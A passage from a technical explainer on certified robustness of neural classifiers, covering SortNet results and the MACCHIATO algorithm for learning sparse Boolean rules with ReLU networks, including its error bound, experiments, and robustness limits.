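| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.4% |

On MNIST, SortNet beat all the earlier methods it was compared with. On CIFAR-10, it did best among the methods that could certify images in a reasonable time. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the loss of accuracy is small for handwritten digits and large for photographs. Some of this loss is unavoidable if fine detail matters, because when two images of different classes differ by less than 2r in every pixel, no classifier can certify both at radius r.

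Neurons that take a maximum are also easy for an L0 attacker to manipulate. Setting one pixel to 1 makes the maximum of all 784 pixels 1, but changes their average by at most 1/784.

### Learning rules that use few bits

If the inputs are bits and the correct rule uses only a few of them, a training method can search for those bits directly. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do this with an algorithm called MACCHIATO. It starts by predicting 0 everywhere, then repeats four steps.

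1. Mark the training examples that the current rule gets wrong.
2. Estimate each bit's average influence on these errors, using pairs of training examples that differ only in that bit.
3. Keep the K most influential bits and find a short logical formula that predicts the errors from them. (An established program, Espresso, finds the formula.)
4. Flip the current rule's answer wherever the formula predicts an error.

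The algorithm then converts the finished rule into a ReLU network that agrees with it on every input made of bits. Their theorem bounds the share of all such inputs that the network gets wrong. With B bits, T training examples and m rounds, this share is at most a constant times

√(m(2ˢ + S·ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T),

where S is the largest number of bits that matter in any round, and δ is a chosen probability of failure. The theorem assumes that:

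- the examples are uniformly random, and each round uses new ones;
- the errors in each round depend on at most S bits, and K is at least S;
- the influence estimates are accurate (failures here add to δ), and the bits that matter stand out clearly from the rest.

The formula is pessimistic for small problems. With S = 8, B = 15, one round, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives an error bound of 0.52 if the constant is 1, which is no better than guessing. Guaranteeing an error below 5% would take about 109,000 examples, although there are only 32,768 possible inputs.

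The method often did much better than this in experiments with random rules. The pair counts in the table are expected values, about T²/2^(B+1).

| Bits that matter | Training examples | K | Pairs per bit | MACCHIATO's accuracy | Espresso on all bits at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 15 | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| 8 of 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 1 | 60.7% | 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 32,768 | 10 | 512 | 60.6% | 57.1% |
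| 8 of 20 | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 524,288 | 91.8% | unfinished after 3 hours |

In the first row, an ordinarily trained ReLU network of similar size reached 72.7%. The second row had only about one pair per bit, too few to tell which bits mattered. In the last row, the training data included every possible input, but the algorithm still made errors because each formula could use only six of the eight bits. Ordinary training reached 100% on the same task. So the method discards informative bits if K is too small or there are too few pairs.

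The algorithm can also miss a rare exception. If the rule is the AND of 30 bits, every label in a realistic sample will almost certainly be 0, so the algorithm returns the constant 0.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios guarantee accuracy on random inputs, but not robustness. If the learned rule uses eight bits, you can check its robustness exactly by trying all 256 settings. A random rule on eight bits will usually not be robust. Each of the eight single-bit flips changes the answer with probability 1/2, so an attacker who can flip any one bit succeeds on about 99.6% of inputs.

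The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs between 0 and 1. The converted network computes the AND of 30 bits as ReLU(s − 29) − ReLU(s − 30), where s is their sum. Lowering every bit from 1 to 29/30 lowers the output from 1 to 0. With an output threshold of 1/2, the certified L∞ radius is again only 1/60. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 before it enters the network raises the radius to 1/2.
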